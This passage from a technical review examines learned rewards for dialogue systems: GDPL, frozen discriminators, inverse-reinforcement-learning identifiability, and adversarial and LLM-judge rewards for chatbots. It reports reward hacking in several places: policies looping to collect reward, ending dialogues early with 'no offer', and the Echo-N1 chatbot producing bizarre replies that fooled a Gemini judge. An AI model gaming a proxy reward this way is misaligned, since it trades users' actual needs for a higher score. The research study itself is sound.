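Li and colleagues kept the discriminator but took it out of the loop. They had two complaints about training it alongside the policy. The alternation can settle on a poor solution, and it restricts the choice of learning algorithm. DQN, for instance, reuses old dialogues, whose stored rewards go out of date whenever the discriminator changes. (This obstacle isn't absolute. Kostrikov and colleagues reused old experience by rescoring it with the latest discriminator every time.)

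Their method has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, to turn the 392 binary digits of a dialogue state into 64 continuous numbers.
2. Train a generator that turns random noise into a fake state and one of 300 combinations of acts, using the Gumbel-Softmax for the acts. Train a discriminator against it, with pairs from human dialogues as positive examples.
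3. Give the discriminator two further kinds of negative example: fakes from earlier in training, and human states paired with the wrong action.
4. Discard the generator, freeze the discriminator and train the policy.

The frozen discriminator scored held-out human pairs at about 0.74 on average; the average would have been 0.5 if the generator had imitated humans perfectly. The reward is informative partly because the imitation was imperfect, and probably also because many of the mismatched actions were easy to recognise.

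A frozen discriminator can't push back when the policy overuses an action, as the phone-number example showed. Li and colleagues avoided relying on it alone. Their reward is

$$r = r_{\text{handcrafted}} + \log D(s,a),$$

where the handcrafted part is the usual 80 points for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn. An act that scores 0.74 costs the policy another 0.30 points, and one that scores 0.1 costs 2.30. Over 11 turns, always choosing the more human act would save 22 points, while success is worth 120 points more than failure. The discriminator thus turns a flat charge for each turn into one that varies with the action. The user's goal still determines most of the total, so the experiment doesn't test human-likeness as a reward in its own right.

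The paper tests whether human-likeness helps a policy whose reward already reflects the correct final outcome. With DQN, adding the discriminator's score to the handcrafted reward raised the success rate from 87.0% to 98.5% and shortened the average dialogue from 14.96 turns to 11.04. These are averages over eight runs, using the version of each agent that performed best during training. The 11.5-point gain is good evidence that a fixed score derived from human dialogues can guide a policy before it reaches the success bonus.

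More imitation didn't have the same effect. Starting DQN with human examples and gradually removing them raised the handcrafted agent's success rate to 90.6%, but lowered that of the agent with the discriminator to 93.7%. Keeping the human examples throughout training lowered the handcrafted agent's success rate to 74.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples limit exploration. Human dialogues may therefore be more useful for scoring a policy's attempts than as examples for it to imitate, at least once success is part of the reward.

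### What happened to the adversarial methods in that test?

Li and colleagues also trained policies with GAIL and with GDPL's reward model in this setting, where the policy picks one of the 300 combinations at each turn. Both policies started at about 33% success after imitation and levelled off at about 81%. PPO with the handcrafted reward reached about 87%.

The adversarial agents could hardly learn without regular examples of human dialogue, so the researchers supplied these throughout training. They then trained a control agent with the same examples but no discriminator or reward model. It did better than both adversarial agents, which means the adversarial signal made imitation worse in this setting.

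Li and colleagues tried various settings for the adversarial methods without success. They note that Takanobu and colleagues used an action space about half the size and let the policy decide on each act separately, which makes it easier to succeed by selecting as many acts as possible. They don't claim that GDPL's original results were wrong.

The set-up also changed how well the handcrafted reward worked. PPO succeeded in about 87% of dialogues in Li and colleagues' experiment, compared with 59.1% in Takanobu and colleagues'. One difference is that Li and colleagues' dialogue state records how many times the user has repeated their last act. A policy can use this count to try something else when the dialogue is stuck. Nobody has tested how much the counter mattered, but getting stuck is important in explaining what GDPL's reward does.

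### Did the reward transfer to an unseen domain?

Li and colleagues tested whether the discriminator had only memorised which acts follow which, in which case it should be useless in a domain missing from its training. They described each action by its domain, act and slot separately, so that giving a restaurant's price and giving a hotel's price would have similar representations. They then trained the discriminator without any hotel dialogues and used it to help train an agent that handled hotels.

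The agent learned better than one trained with the handcrafted reward alone, though not as well as agents whose discriminators were trained on every domain. Some of what the discriminator learned must therefore apply to other domains. One likely example is the rule "when the user requests something, provide it", which is useful in any domain. But some hotel features, such as stars, parking and internet access, had no equivalent in the training domains, and the handcrafted part of the reward still checked whether the agent had met the user's constraints on them.

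Another encouraging sign is that the DQN agent trained only on the handcrafted reward also earned steadily higher scores from the discriminator, which played no part in its training. At least in this simulator, learning to succeed made the agent's choices look more human, though it doesn't follow that looking more human would make an agent succeed.

### Rewards for repeating the same exchange

Shimoyama and colleagues (2023) asked what the adversarial term in GDPL's objective contributes. Their answer involves loop dialogues, which they define as dialogues where the same state-action pair occurs at two different turns. In their example, the user requests details of a restaurant, and the system asks whether they would like to try it. Both then repeat what they said, and the state never changes.

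GDPL's estimator maximises its average score on human pairs minus its average score on the policy's pairs. Without the second term, nothing would lower a score, so training would give every pair in the human dialogues a high positive score. The policy could then earn more by repeating one sensible exchange than by finishing the task. If each of these pairs earned 5 points, with a discount factor of 0.99, a successful seven-turn dialogue would earn 34 points and a loop that ran to the 40-turn limit would earn 166.

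The three-state example showed the same incentive, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* calculates when delaying earns more than finishing. Suppose each expert action earns one point and any other action earns zero. An agent about to complete the task can take the final point or put off finishing by alternating between useless and expert actions. With discount factor $\gamma$, delaying earns $\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, which exceeds 1 whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.618 and is almost 50 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. In five simulated grid tasks, agents with an always-positive reward almost never reached the goal.

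To see how the adversarial term stops this, Shimoyama and colleagues rewrote the objective as

$$\sum_{s,a} f(s,a)\,\big(p_{\text{human}}(s,a) - p_{\text{policy}}(s,a)\big).$$

Suppose the repeated question makes up 0.1% of the human pairs and 20% of the policy's. Its score is then multiplied by −0.199, so training lowers the score and the policy gets less reward for repeating itself. The same happens to anything else the policy does more often than the clerks. For instance, if the simulator asks for more postcodes than real tourists did, the estimator will tend to lower the score for correctly providing them.

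These multipliers are also why the ideal estimator gives infinite scores. In practice, the size of a score depends on what the clerks did, but also on when training stops and how quickly the policy reacts.

In the experiments, removing the adversarial term had the predicted effect. Loop dialogues became more common as training went on, whereas they became rarer with the term. Conversations also grew longer without it, and the success rate fell behind that of the full method.

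### Replacing the adversary with a density model

If preventing loops is the main contribution of the adversarial term, a direct penalty for repetition should do the job. Shimoyama and colleagues combined such a penalty with a model of how probable each state-action pair is in human dialogues:

$$p_w(s,a) = \frac{e^{f_w(s,a)}}{\sum_{s',a'} e^{f_w(s',a')}}.$$

The sum has far too many terms to compute, so they used noise-contrastive estimation, which avoids it. They generated ten random pairs for every human pair and trained a classifier to tell them apart:

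$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f_w(s,a)}}{e^{f_w(s,a)} + 10\,p_{\text{noise}}(s,a)}.$$

Since the researchers know the probability of each random pair, the best classifier has $e^{f_w}$ equal to the human probability, and they no longer need to compute the sum. This classifier is almost the same as Fu and colleagues' discriminator, except that fixed noise replaces the policy. The method has no adversary, but it still learns its reward by separating human examples from artificial ones.

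The noise may make the classification too easy. Shimoyama and colleagues drew it uniformly, so a typical noise pair combines requests, constraints and acts that make no sense together. A network can reject nearly all of these pairs without learning which of two sensible replies is better. *Variational Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (2018) notes that the choice of noise is particularly important for high-dimensional data such as this.

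The policy's reward is then

$$\hat r(s,a) = \begin{cases} -30{,}000 & \text{if the pair repeats an earlier one in the dialogue} \\ \log p_w(s,a) - f_{\min} - \log \pi_\theta(a|s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $f_{\min}$ is the lowest score among 1,000 random pairs. Subtracting it makes the reward for an ordinary turn positive, so the policy doesn't gain reward by ending the conversation early.

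A result from robotics helps explain what the penalty replaces. Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, show that an agent matches the expert's occupancy measure if it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log \rho_{\text{human}}(s,a)] + H(\rho_\pi).$$

The reward in the left-hand term can stay fixed throughout training. The entropy term rewards the agent for spreading its visits over many state-action pairs, through a bonus of $-\log \pi(a|s)$ for rare actions plus $-\log \rho_\pi(s)$ for rare states. Shimoyama and colleagues' formula includes the action bonus but not the state bonus. A policy that spends 80% of its turns in one state would get a state bonus of 0.22 there, compared with 3.91 in a state where it spends 2%. The repetition penalty discourages the most damaging way of overusing a state, but it does not discourage the others.

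Over 50 rounds of training with five random seeds, the new method suppressed loops, shortened dialogues and achieved a higher success rate than GDPL. Shimoyama and colleagues report these results as curves rather than final numbers, and all of them come from the agenda-based simulator.

### Why did GDPL start ending dialogues with "no offer"?

GDPL's success rate fell after the tenth round. Its policy had begun to tell more and more users that nothing matched their request. The simulator ends the conversation as soon as it receives this "no offer" act, so the policy cannot answer the remaining questions or make the remaining bookings. The other two methods, the density model and GDPL without the adversarial term, never ended a dialogue this way.

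Shimoyama and colleagues regard this as mode collapse. Their evidence is that the decline disappeared when they removed every human dialogue containing a "no offer" and trained GDPL again.

That test shows that the policy had been copying something clerks do, but not why the policy did it so often. Another possible explanation is that the policy was ending dialogues early to avoid negative rewards. Mostly negative rewards encourage early endings, and GDPL's objective doesn't fix the overall level of its scores. In one of the grid tasks, the agent had to open a red door, but opening any of four doors ended the episode. An agent that received a fixed penalty per step headed for the nearest door. In this simulator, a "no offer" is the quickest way to end the dialogue.

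This explanation also fits the two methods that avoided the problem, since both gave positive rewards for ordinary turns and so created no incentive to end the dialogue early. Removing the "no offer" dialogues would work under either explanation, because the estimator would then score "no offer" as unlike anything a clerk does. Adding a positive constant to GDPL's reward at every turn would help to distinguish the two explanations, as it would remove the incentive to end the dialogue without changing which acts look human. Shimoyama and colleagues didn't try this.

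The simulator's rule makes the failure worse than it would be with people. When clerks in MultiWOZ say "no offer", customers give a fallback, such as a different price range, and the conversation continues. The estimator learned from these dialogues, where the act was a normal step towards a booking, but the policy used it in a simulator where it ends the conversation.

### What is left for an inferred goal to explain?

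The GDPL paper attributed its policy's success to the estimator inferring the user's goal. The imitation results weaken that explanation. A supervised policy, which has no reward function and does not infer goals, succeeded in 86.3% of dialogues. It only had to respond reliably to the constraints and requests in the dialogue state, because the simulator eventually expresses all of them.

In the rerun, plain imitation accounted for 57.2 points of GDPL's 81.7. The other 24.5 came from training with the simulator under the learned reward. Simulator training alone can't explain that gain, since PPO had the same training with the handcrafted reward and gained nothing.

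Escaping from loops probably explains a good part of the gains. GDPL cut the average dialogue from 12.66 turns to 7.80, which is what we'd expect if the plain imitator often got stuck, as the PPO policy did in the failed hotel dialogue described earlier. Recognising such a loop requires no knowledge of the user's goal beyond the request the user keeps repeating. But no study has measured how much of the gains comes from escaping loops. Shimoyama and colleagues changed the estimator, the level of the reward and the treatment of repeats at once, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

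The strongest evidence that human dialogues provide something more is that Li and colleagues gained 11.5 points by adding a frozen discriminator to the success reward. The discriminator helped the policy find good actions sooner, but the reward already contained the user's goal, so the gain is not evidence that the discriminator had inferred that goal.

Researchers could narrow down the answer with a small experiment. They would start from the plain imitator and train a policy with a constant positive reward for every turn and a large penalty for repeats, using no learned score. If this policy matched GDPL, the human dialogues would be contributing only through the initial imitation. If it fell well short, the difference would measure what the learned reward adds beyond encouraging the policy to continue without repeating itself.

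## Can human dialogues reveal the user's goal even in principle?

An experiment with a limited corpus can't settle what a learned reward can capture, because a failure might only mean there was too little data. Theorists have avoided this problem by asking which reward functions we could rule out with unlimited demonstrations and perfect training.

The answer depends on whose goal we mean. Each user has a private wish, such as a quiet Italian restaurant on Wednesday. The clerk has a general aim, which may be to serve users well or to finish the task and get paid. Clerks also have habits, meaning how often they take each action in each state. Only the habits are directly visible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that we can estimate them by counting, given enough recordings.

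Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the aim of the person whose actions it models. In GDPL that person is the clerk, so even a perfect result would describe what clerks try to do for users in general. The policy would still have to infer each user's goal from the conversation.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Researchers have known since the earliest inverse reinforcement learning algorithms that many rewards can explain the same behavior. A reward of zero for every action makes every policy optimal, including the clerks', so it "explains" any corpus. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the large set of rewards that make an observed policy optimal, and suggests choosing one under which that policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rule selects a reward, but nothing in the data shows that it is the right one.

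Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had already proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a shaping term, such as the part of GDPL's estimator that scores progress between states, leaves the best policy unchanged. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. Engineers can therefore add hints of this form without harm, but someone inferring a reward from behaviour can't tell whether it contains such a term. For example, clerks who value learning the user's constraints for its own sake may act just like clerks who value it only as a step towards a booking.

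People who choose better actions more often, as maximum-entropy methods assume, reveal more than people who always choose the best one, because the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. Cao and colleagues worked out what remains unknown in that case. For a policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, pick any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. The reward

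$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

then makes $\pi$ the best policy, where $\lambda$ is the weight on entropy and $s'$ is the next state. With 100 states and 5 actions, a reward function consists of 500 numbers. The policy supplies only 400 independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 100 are the values of $v$, and the demonstrations leave them completely open.

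Setting $v$ to zero and $\lambda$ to 1 gives $f = \log \pi(a|s)$, which rewards an action only for how often clerks take it in that state. In the phone-number example, another choice of $v$ gives both actions zero reward but makes the state after giving the number worth 1.39 points more than the state after the other action. This second reward describes a purpose rather than a habit, but it produces the same 80/20 split. Collecting more dialogues therefore can't rule out a reward for pure habit.

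Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the analysis to rewards that depend on what happens next. Demonstrations then also can't determine how an action's reward is split among its possible consequences, because any split with the same average fits them equally well. The reward for transitions that can never occur could be anything. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly proves that, for continuous states and actions in a fixed environment, demonstrations determine the reward only up to shaping and changes to the rewards of state-action pairs that never occur.

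### When does the ambiguity matter?

Skalse and colleagues explain that ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining candidate rewards lead to the same outcome. All the rewards that fit the clerks' behaviour lead to the same behaviour with the same users, so it doesn't matter which one training finds unless the users change.

Suppose a system offers a hotel, and 80% of users accept while 20% object. The following rewards for making the offer all have the same average, so clerks trying to earn any of them would act identically.

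| What the reward values | User accepts | User objects | Average if 80% accept | Average if 50% accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The offer itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Acceptance | 5 | −15 | 1 | −5 |
| Objections | −1 | 9 | 1 | 4 |

If users become pickier, making the offer is a mistake under one reward and an even better choice under another. Skalse and colleagues prove that such disagreement can arise for every action whose consequences have changed, leaving the learned reward essentially unconstrained in the new environment. The proof requires a reward that can depend freely on the next state. GDPL's estimator uses the next state only in its shaping term, so it avoids this version of the problem.

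It doesn't avoid a related problem, which Fu and colleagues describe. Suppose that asking for the price range usually gets an answer, and the answer makes a good booking more likely. A reward that depends on the state and action can give 2 points for asking because it often leads to a good booking. If new users usually reply that they don't mind, the question stops being useful but still earns 2 points, because the reward reflects how the old users replied.

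Recording conversations with different kinds of users can also help. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour with the same aim in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates, determines the reward up to a constant. Researchers might record the same clerks with patient customers and with customers likely to hang up. Clerks who give the phone number as a step towards a booking might stop when time is short, while those who give it out of habit would continue. The two groups of customers would have to differ a lot, because otherwise small errors in estimating the clerks' behaviour could produce large errors in the reward. The clerks would also need to keep the same aim with both groups, but a clerk dealing with an impatient caller may just want the call to end.

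### When does adversarial training recover the true reward?

Fu and colleagues proved that their method can recover the true reward up to a constant, given the following assumptions:

- The true reward $r(s)$ depends only on the state, and so does the learned score $g(s)$.
- Each action in each state has exactly one possible next state.
- The demonstrations come from an optimal policy, in the maximum-entropy sense.
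- The states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect every state to every other.
- Training reaches the optimum.

The proof is short. At the optimum, the estimator's output equals the log of the expert's probability of the action. For an optimal expert, this is the action's advantage, the amount by which it beats the expert's average prospects in that state. With $V$ for the true value of a state and $h$ for the shaping network, this means that

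$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

for every possible step. Moving the terms around gives

$$g(s) - r(s) + V(s) - h(s) = \gamma\,[V(s') - h(s')].$$

The left side depends only on the current state, so the right side must be the same for every state that could come next. The links extend this equality to all states. Therefore $V - h$ is constant, and so is $g - r$.

The argument fails if $g$ can depend on the action, as it can in GDPL. The first equation then also holds when $h$ is zero and $g$ is the log of the clerks' probability of taking that action, a reward that reflects only the clerks' habits.

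Fu and colleagues saw the difference in experiments. In a maze, an agent learned a reward from an expert that went around one side of a wall. The opening was then moved to the other side, and the agent had to reach the same target. Only their method with a state-only reward reached it consistently. With rewards that could depend on the action, the agent followed the old path, which was now blocked. In another task, a four-legged robot learned to run and then lost the use of two legs. With the state-only reward, it learned to crawl and scored 130.3, while training on the true reward gave 315.5. Recovery was therefore partial even in favourable conditions, where the experts were policies trained on the true reward and so there was a correct answer to find.

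### Do the conditions hold for dialogue?

Removing the action from $g$ so that the reward depends only on the state would lose little, because GDPL's dialogue state includes the system's previous acts. An act can be rewarded one turn later, through the state that records it. A more serious problem is that the user's satisfaction depends on a private wish that the state doesn't contain. If two users in the same state want different things, their rewards can differ, and no function of the state can equal both.

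Dialogue transitions are not deterministic, since users can answer a question in many ways. Cao and colleagues extended the theorem to random transitions, provided each state has at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states. GDPL meets this condition only if each act has exactly one possible reply, which would make the transitions deterministic again. This is because the next state records what the system just said, so different acts always lead to different states. If a system has 10 possible acts and each has 4 possible replies, there are 40 possible next states but only 10 independent effects. Cao and colleagues also give a more general test, which a dialogue system might still pass, but applying it requires knowing the probability of every reply.

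The proof also requires the policy and the expert to act in the same environment. In GDPL, the experts were clerks who served people, but the policy serves a simulator, so there is no reason to expect the proof's central equation to hold.

The theorem's optimal expert can be a clerk who makes mistakes, but worse mistakes must be rarer. An action that is 3 points worse than another should be about a twentieth as likely, since $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. Real clerks may forget something important simply because it's easy to forget. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or noisy in the way the theorem requires.

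Researchers also dispute whether links between states are enough. Cao and colleagues object that Fu and colleagues don't say precisely how much choice the expert must have. If only one action were available, all the states could still be linked, but the demonstrations would reveal nothing about the reward because the expert would have made no choices. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a stricter condition on the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. Their counterexample has three states that are linked but fail this condition. The middle state leads to each of the three with equal probability, and each of the others leads only to itself.

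This counterexample resembles a conversation, which can continue, end well or end badly. Zhang and colleagues admit that the condition can't be tested when the transition probabilities are unknown, but they expect messy real-world data to satisfy it. If different endings count as different states, dialogues would always fail this condition, because a finished dialogue never moves to another state. The counterexample is less damaging than it looks, though, because the condition averages over the expert's actions. If one act tended to produce the good ending and another the bad one, the clerks' choices would show which ending they preferred.

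Training also creates a practical obstacle. Fu and colleagues observe that the reward at the end of training tends to fit the latest policy and lose the signal that trained earlier ones, which makes it hard to reuse. They reduced this problem by including samples from the previous 20 rounds among the classifier's negative examples. GDPL's algorithm takes its negative examples only from the current policy's dialogues.

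### A constraint that changes late

Imagine a corpus in which every clerk asks for the user's constraints, names a restaurant, books it, gives the reference number and says goodbye. Every booking meets the user's constraints. Two rewards explain this corpus:

- The outcome reward pays 10 points if, at the goodbye, the user has the reference number of a booking that meets their constraints as they then stand.
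- The routine reward pays 2 points for each act that comes next in the usual sequence and subtracts 1 for any other act.

Both give every recorded dialogue 10 points. Now suppose a user gets the reference number for a table for two on Wednesday, then says the booking has to be for Thursday.

| Dialogue | Outcome reward | Routine reward |
|---|---|---|
| No late change | 10 | 10 |
| Late change; system rebooks, gives the new number, says goodbye | 10 | 8 |
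| Late change; system says goodbye | 0 | 10 |

A policy trained on the outcome reward rebooks the table, while one trained on the routine reward says goodbye, like the agent in the maze that followed the old path into a wall. We could never distinguish the two rewards by collecting more dialogues of the same kind, because they differ only in a situation that no clerk faced.

Real corpora are more varied than this. Takanobu and colleagues note that users in MultiWOZ were encouraged to change their goals, and that the corpus stores both the original and final versions. Their simulator also starts some dialogues with a goal that will change. But the typical change is the fallback after a failed search, which comes early in the dialogue. An estimator could learn from these cases that a new constraint calls for a new search, which would handle the Thursday request correctly. It could equally learn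 that a reference number is followed by a goodbye. Both rules fit the early changes, so which one it learned would depend on the network's inductive biases.

Takanobu and colleagues suggest that policies trained on the handcrafted reward succeeded less often partly because they failed to detect changes of goal. But they don't report separate results for goals that changed and goals that stayed the same, so it's unclear whether GDPL handled changes better.

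If the corpus included late changes and the clerks rebooked, it would rule out this particular routine reward, but a reward for a longer routine that includes rebooking would fit. That reward would do no harm in the situations the corpus covers, since following the longer routine gives users what they asked for.

### Users who say the same thing

A corpus can't reveal a wish that never affects the conversation, however varied its dialogues are. Suppose that in each of two towns, 1,000 people ask for a restaurant in the centre. The clerk names a quiet one, and everyone accepts it and says goodbye. In the first town, 900 of them wanted somewhere quiet, while in the second, 900 wanted somewhere lively but were too polite to say so. The dialogues are the same in both towns, but the clerk satisfied 90% of users in the first and 10% in the second.

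The two sets of recordings are identical. A discriminator trained on either would learn the same function and give every dialogue the same score. In general, if $g$ is a user's goal and $x$ is what the discriminator receives, then

$$p_{\text{human}}(x) = \sum_g p(g)\, p_{\text{human}}(x|g).$$

The best discriminator depends on the left side, which is a sum over the goals. Any two populations of users with the same sum therefore produce the same reward, however large the network or corpus.

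Dialogue acts make more users look identical than their words do. One person might ask for "somewhere central where we can talk" and another for "somewhere central for a birthday", but the acts have no slot for either hint, so both become a request for a restaurant in the centre. A discriminator that read the words could tell these two users apart, but not users who used the same words.

Giving the discriminator the user's goal would break the tie, and researchers could do this during training because MultiWOZ stores each user's assigned goal. But scoring new dialogues would then require each new user's goal, which learned rewards were meant to make unnecessary.

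### Would copying clerks still serve most users?

A policy can serve users well even if nobody has identified the true reward and the learned reward describes only the clerks' habits, not their purpose. Suppose clerks satisfy 95% of users, and the dialogue state records everything the clerks relied on, including what users asked for. A policy that chooses dialogue acts exactly as the clerks do in every state would then have the same conversations with the same users, and satisfy 95% of them too.

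The match doesn't have to be perfect. If the policy departs from the clerks' behaviour in 1% of turns, a seven-turn dialogue has a $1 - 0.99^7 = 6.8\%$ chance of including a departure. Even if every departure ruined the dialogue, the policy would satisfy at least 88% of users. This is the best argument for rewarding human-likeness, and it's strong for routine tasks such as booking a table, because most users say what they want and most clerks act on it. In MultiWOZ, for example, nearly all of the clerks' bookings met the users' constraints.

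The argument starts from the clerks' own performance, so their mistakes matter. Shared mistakes are more serious than random ones, which a policy will avoid if it always picks the most common act. If half the clerks forget to mention that a hotel has no parking, the inferred reward treats mentioning it and leaving it out as equally good. If nearly all of them forget, the reward penalises a policy for mentioning it. The recordings can't show whether clerks left something out by mistake or because they thought it unimportant.

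The clerks and the policy both serve users less well when users don't say everything they want. This probably happened even in MultiWOZ, where users had a written list of goals but seem to have forgotten parts of it. Training the policy to match the clerks can't fix such omissions. A good assistant might ask whether the user needs anything else, but the reward would encourage the policy to ask only as often as the clerks did.

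The argument also assumes that clerks have encountered the states the policy reaches. Takanobu and colleagues count 71,544 turns in MultiWOZ, a tiny fraction of the number of possible state-action combinations. A new conversation will often reach a state that is not in the corpus, and the estimator has to judge it from similar states. These are probably similar enough for an ordinary request with an unusual mix of constraints. But when a user wants to change a booking after getting the reference number, the nearest examples may be ones in which the clerk said goodbye.

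## Can a system fool the classifier without conversing better?

If a restaurant system fools the discriminator but books the wrong table, researchers can find the error by checking the booking. Open-domain conversation can be about anything and has no task to complete, so it has no such outcome to check. Human-likeness can then be the whole reward, and researchers have to ask people whether the conversation has improved. Some systems trained this way gave replies that people preferred, while others earned high discriminator scores with replies that made little sense.

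### Training a chatbot on film subtitles

Jiwei Li, Will Monroe and colleagues took this approach in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*. Their system learned from film subtitles to reply to the two preceding utterances, choosing one word at a time. A discriminator took those utterances and the reply as input and estimated the probability that a person had written the reply, which served as the reward.

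A single score for a whole reply is a poor measure of its individual words. In the researchers' example, someone asks for a name. A person answers "I am John" and the system answers "I don't know". The low score counts equally against all three words, although "I" was a good start. The researchers tried two ways of scoring unfinished replies. One was to sample completions of each unfinished reply and score those, as Yu and colleagues had done. At five completions per unfinished reply, a 20-word reply needed 100 completions. The other was to train the discriminator on unfinished replies, which was much faster but made it less accurate. Sampling completions gave better results.

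Training still broke down after a few hours, even when the system had first learned to reply through supervised training. The reward scores the system's own replies but never provides a better one. If the system gets worse for a while, the discriminator recognises nearly everything it writes as machine-written. All the rewards are then about equally low, and random variation is very unlikely to produce a good sentence.

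To solve this, the researchers also trained the system on human replies, each with a reward of 1. They point out that this amounts to standard supervised training, so the final method alternates between training the system to imitate people and training it to fool the classifier.

Crowdworkers preferred the adversarial system's replies to those of a strong baseline, which generates many candidates and ranks them by how easily the original message can be guessed from them. ("I don't know" ranks low because it could follow almost anything.) On a sample of 200 items, with three judges for each, the adversarial system won 62% of the single-turn comparisons and lost 18%. In three-turn conversations between simulated agents, it won 72% and lost 10%. These margins are too large to be due to chance, though the judges only read the conversations rather than taking part in them.

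### Random replies that pass for human

Jiwei Li and colleagues also measured human-likeness directly. For each system, they trained a separate evaluator to tell the system's replies from human ones, and counted how often the evaluator was wrong. If the replies were indistinguishable from human ones, it would be wrong 50% of the time.

| How the system produces replies | Fools the evaluator | Distinguishable from random human replies |
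|---|---|---|
| Searching for the most probable reply | 3.7% | 94.2% |
| The baseline in the human comparison | 7.3% | 95.3% |
| Adversarial training | 9.8% | 95.2% |
| Random sampling | 37.2% | 67.9% |

The evaluator still detected the adversarial system nine times out of ten, only slightly less often than the baseline that people had liked much less. An ordinary supervised model that picked each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it had learned, came closest to passing as human, though its replies were sometimes irrelevant or ungrammatical. Asked how long someone had had a "falling sickness", it replied "well everything you did was totally untrue", while the adversarial system replied "A few months, I guess."

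Random sampling probably does well because it doesn't overuse common replies. A model that always looks for the most probable reply produces "I don't know" far too often. If people use that reply 5% of the time and the system uses it 50% of the time, the best discriminator gives it a score of only 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5) = 0.09. Sampling brings the frequencies of common phrases closer to the human ones. A perfect discriminator would still detect that many of the replies don't fit the message, but this evaluator often didn't. The 37.2% therefore partly reflects the evaluator's weakness.

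The right-hand column of the table shows the check that exposed the problem. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish each system's replies from randomly chosen human replies, where guessing would be right half the time. Random human replies are fluent but unrelated to the message, so they should be easy to tell apart from replies that address it. The classifier was right for 95.2% of the adversarial system's replies, but for only 67.9% of the sampled ones.

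This check can't replace the evaluator, because a dull system passes it easily. One that searched for the most probable reply scored 94.2%. A good system needs to do well on both measures, and none of the systems did.

The researchers also tested the evaluator on four cases where they knew what its accuracy should be. It should have been 50% when both sets of dialogues were human or both were machine-made, and 100% when one set contained random replies or replies taken from one turn too late in the conversation. The evaluator behind the table was off by an average of 19 percentage points. The adversarial system's 2.5-point lead over the baseline is hard to interpret with an evaluator this unreliable.

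### What does a discriminator notice?

Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, examined which replies a discriminator scores highly. They used the model behind Smart Reply, a Google feature that suggests short answers to emails. Given an email and a reply, the discriminator classified the reply as written by a person or by the model. It was right 62.5% of the time, almost the same as the evaluator's accuracy on sampled replies in the film-subtitle experiment.

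They then generated 100 replies to each of 100 emails and ranked them by the discriminator's score. Longer replies scored higher, even when incoherent. Among replies of the same length, less common wording scored higher, such as "Ya" over "Yes", and "Thank you" never ranked near the top.

Both preferences reflect real faults in the model's replies, which were too short and relied on stock phrases. However, a discriminator only needs features that separate the two sets of replies, and length and rare words are easy to detect. A system rewarded by this discriminator could improve its score by rambling. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that a model that fooled the discriminator more often would also do better with human judges.

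### A reward for each word

Ziming Li, Julia Kiseleva and Maarten de Rijke tried to improve the signal in *Dialogue Generation*. They replaced the discriminator with a reward model that scores each word, given the conversation and the words so far. Like GDPL, it uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, but it handles the partition function differently. GDPL lowers the scores of all the policy's examples equally. Here, training lowers the score of a sampled reply $\tau$ in proportion to

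$$w(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{q(\tau)},$$

where $R$ is its total reward and $q$ is the probability that the system would produce it. Suppose two replies have the same reward, but the system produces one 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time. The rarer reply gets ten times the weight whenever it appears, so the two have the same influence overall. This makes the sampled replies stand in for those that the reward function predicts people would give.

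The researchers trained several systems on film scripts and had crowdworkers rate 500 replies from each as 0 (unusable), 1 (acceptable but generic) or 2 (good).

| Training method | Unusable replies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 69% | 0.40 |
| The 2017 discriminator method | 70% | 0.39 |
| The same, with a bonus for varied replies | 59% | 0.53 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 59% | 0.54 |

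In this test, the 2017 method did no better than supervised training. It had succeeded originally, and the difference could come from the data or from how carefully each team tuned it. Nearly all the improvement came from the bonus, an entropy term like GDPL's. Inverse reinforcement learning added only 0.01 to the average score, but it won 36% of direct comparisons with the bonus-only system and lost 27%. It beat the 2017 method by 47% to 28%.

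Agreement between the crowdworkers was low (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Even the best system gave an unusable reply more than half the time, so a more precise reward for human-likeness didn't produce a system that converses competently.

### A language model as the judge

Researchers can also use a language model as a judge by asking it whether a reply sounds human. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a companion chatbot, giving it a reward of 1 if the judge labelled its reply human and 0 otherwise. The reward kept rising, but the replies became strange. One was a speech against "secular morality" that called the user a hero and a light and ended by repeating the word "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled it human with a confidence of 95 out of 100 and cited the repetition as a sign of strong emotion.

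The team then trained their own judge, a language model that reasons before giving its verdict. It learned from three kinds of example:

- single utterances by people and by language models, without any context
- human conversations in which a language model had rewritten the last reply
- pairs of conversations with their final user messages swapped, so that the replies no longer fitted

One version of the classifier took only the reply as input, and another also took the conversation. The table shows each version's accuracy on an ordinary test set and on a collection of the strange replies that had fooled the original classifier.

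| Judge | Ordinary test | Strange replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
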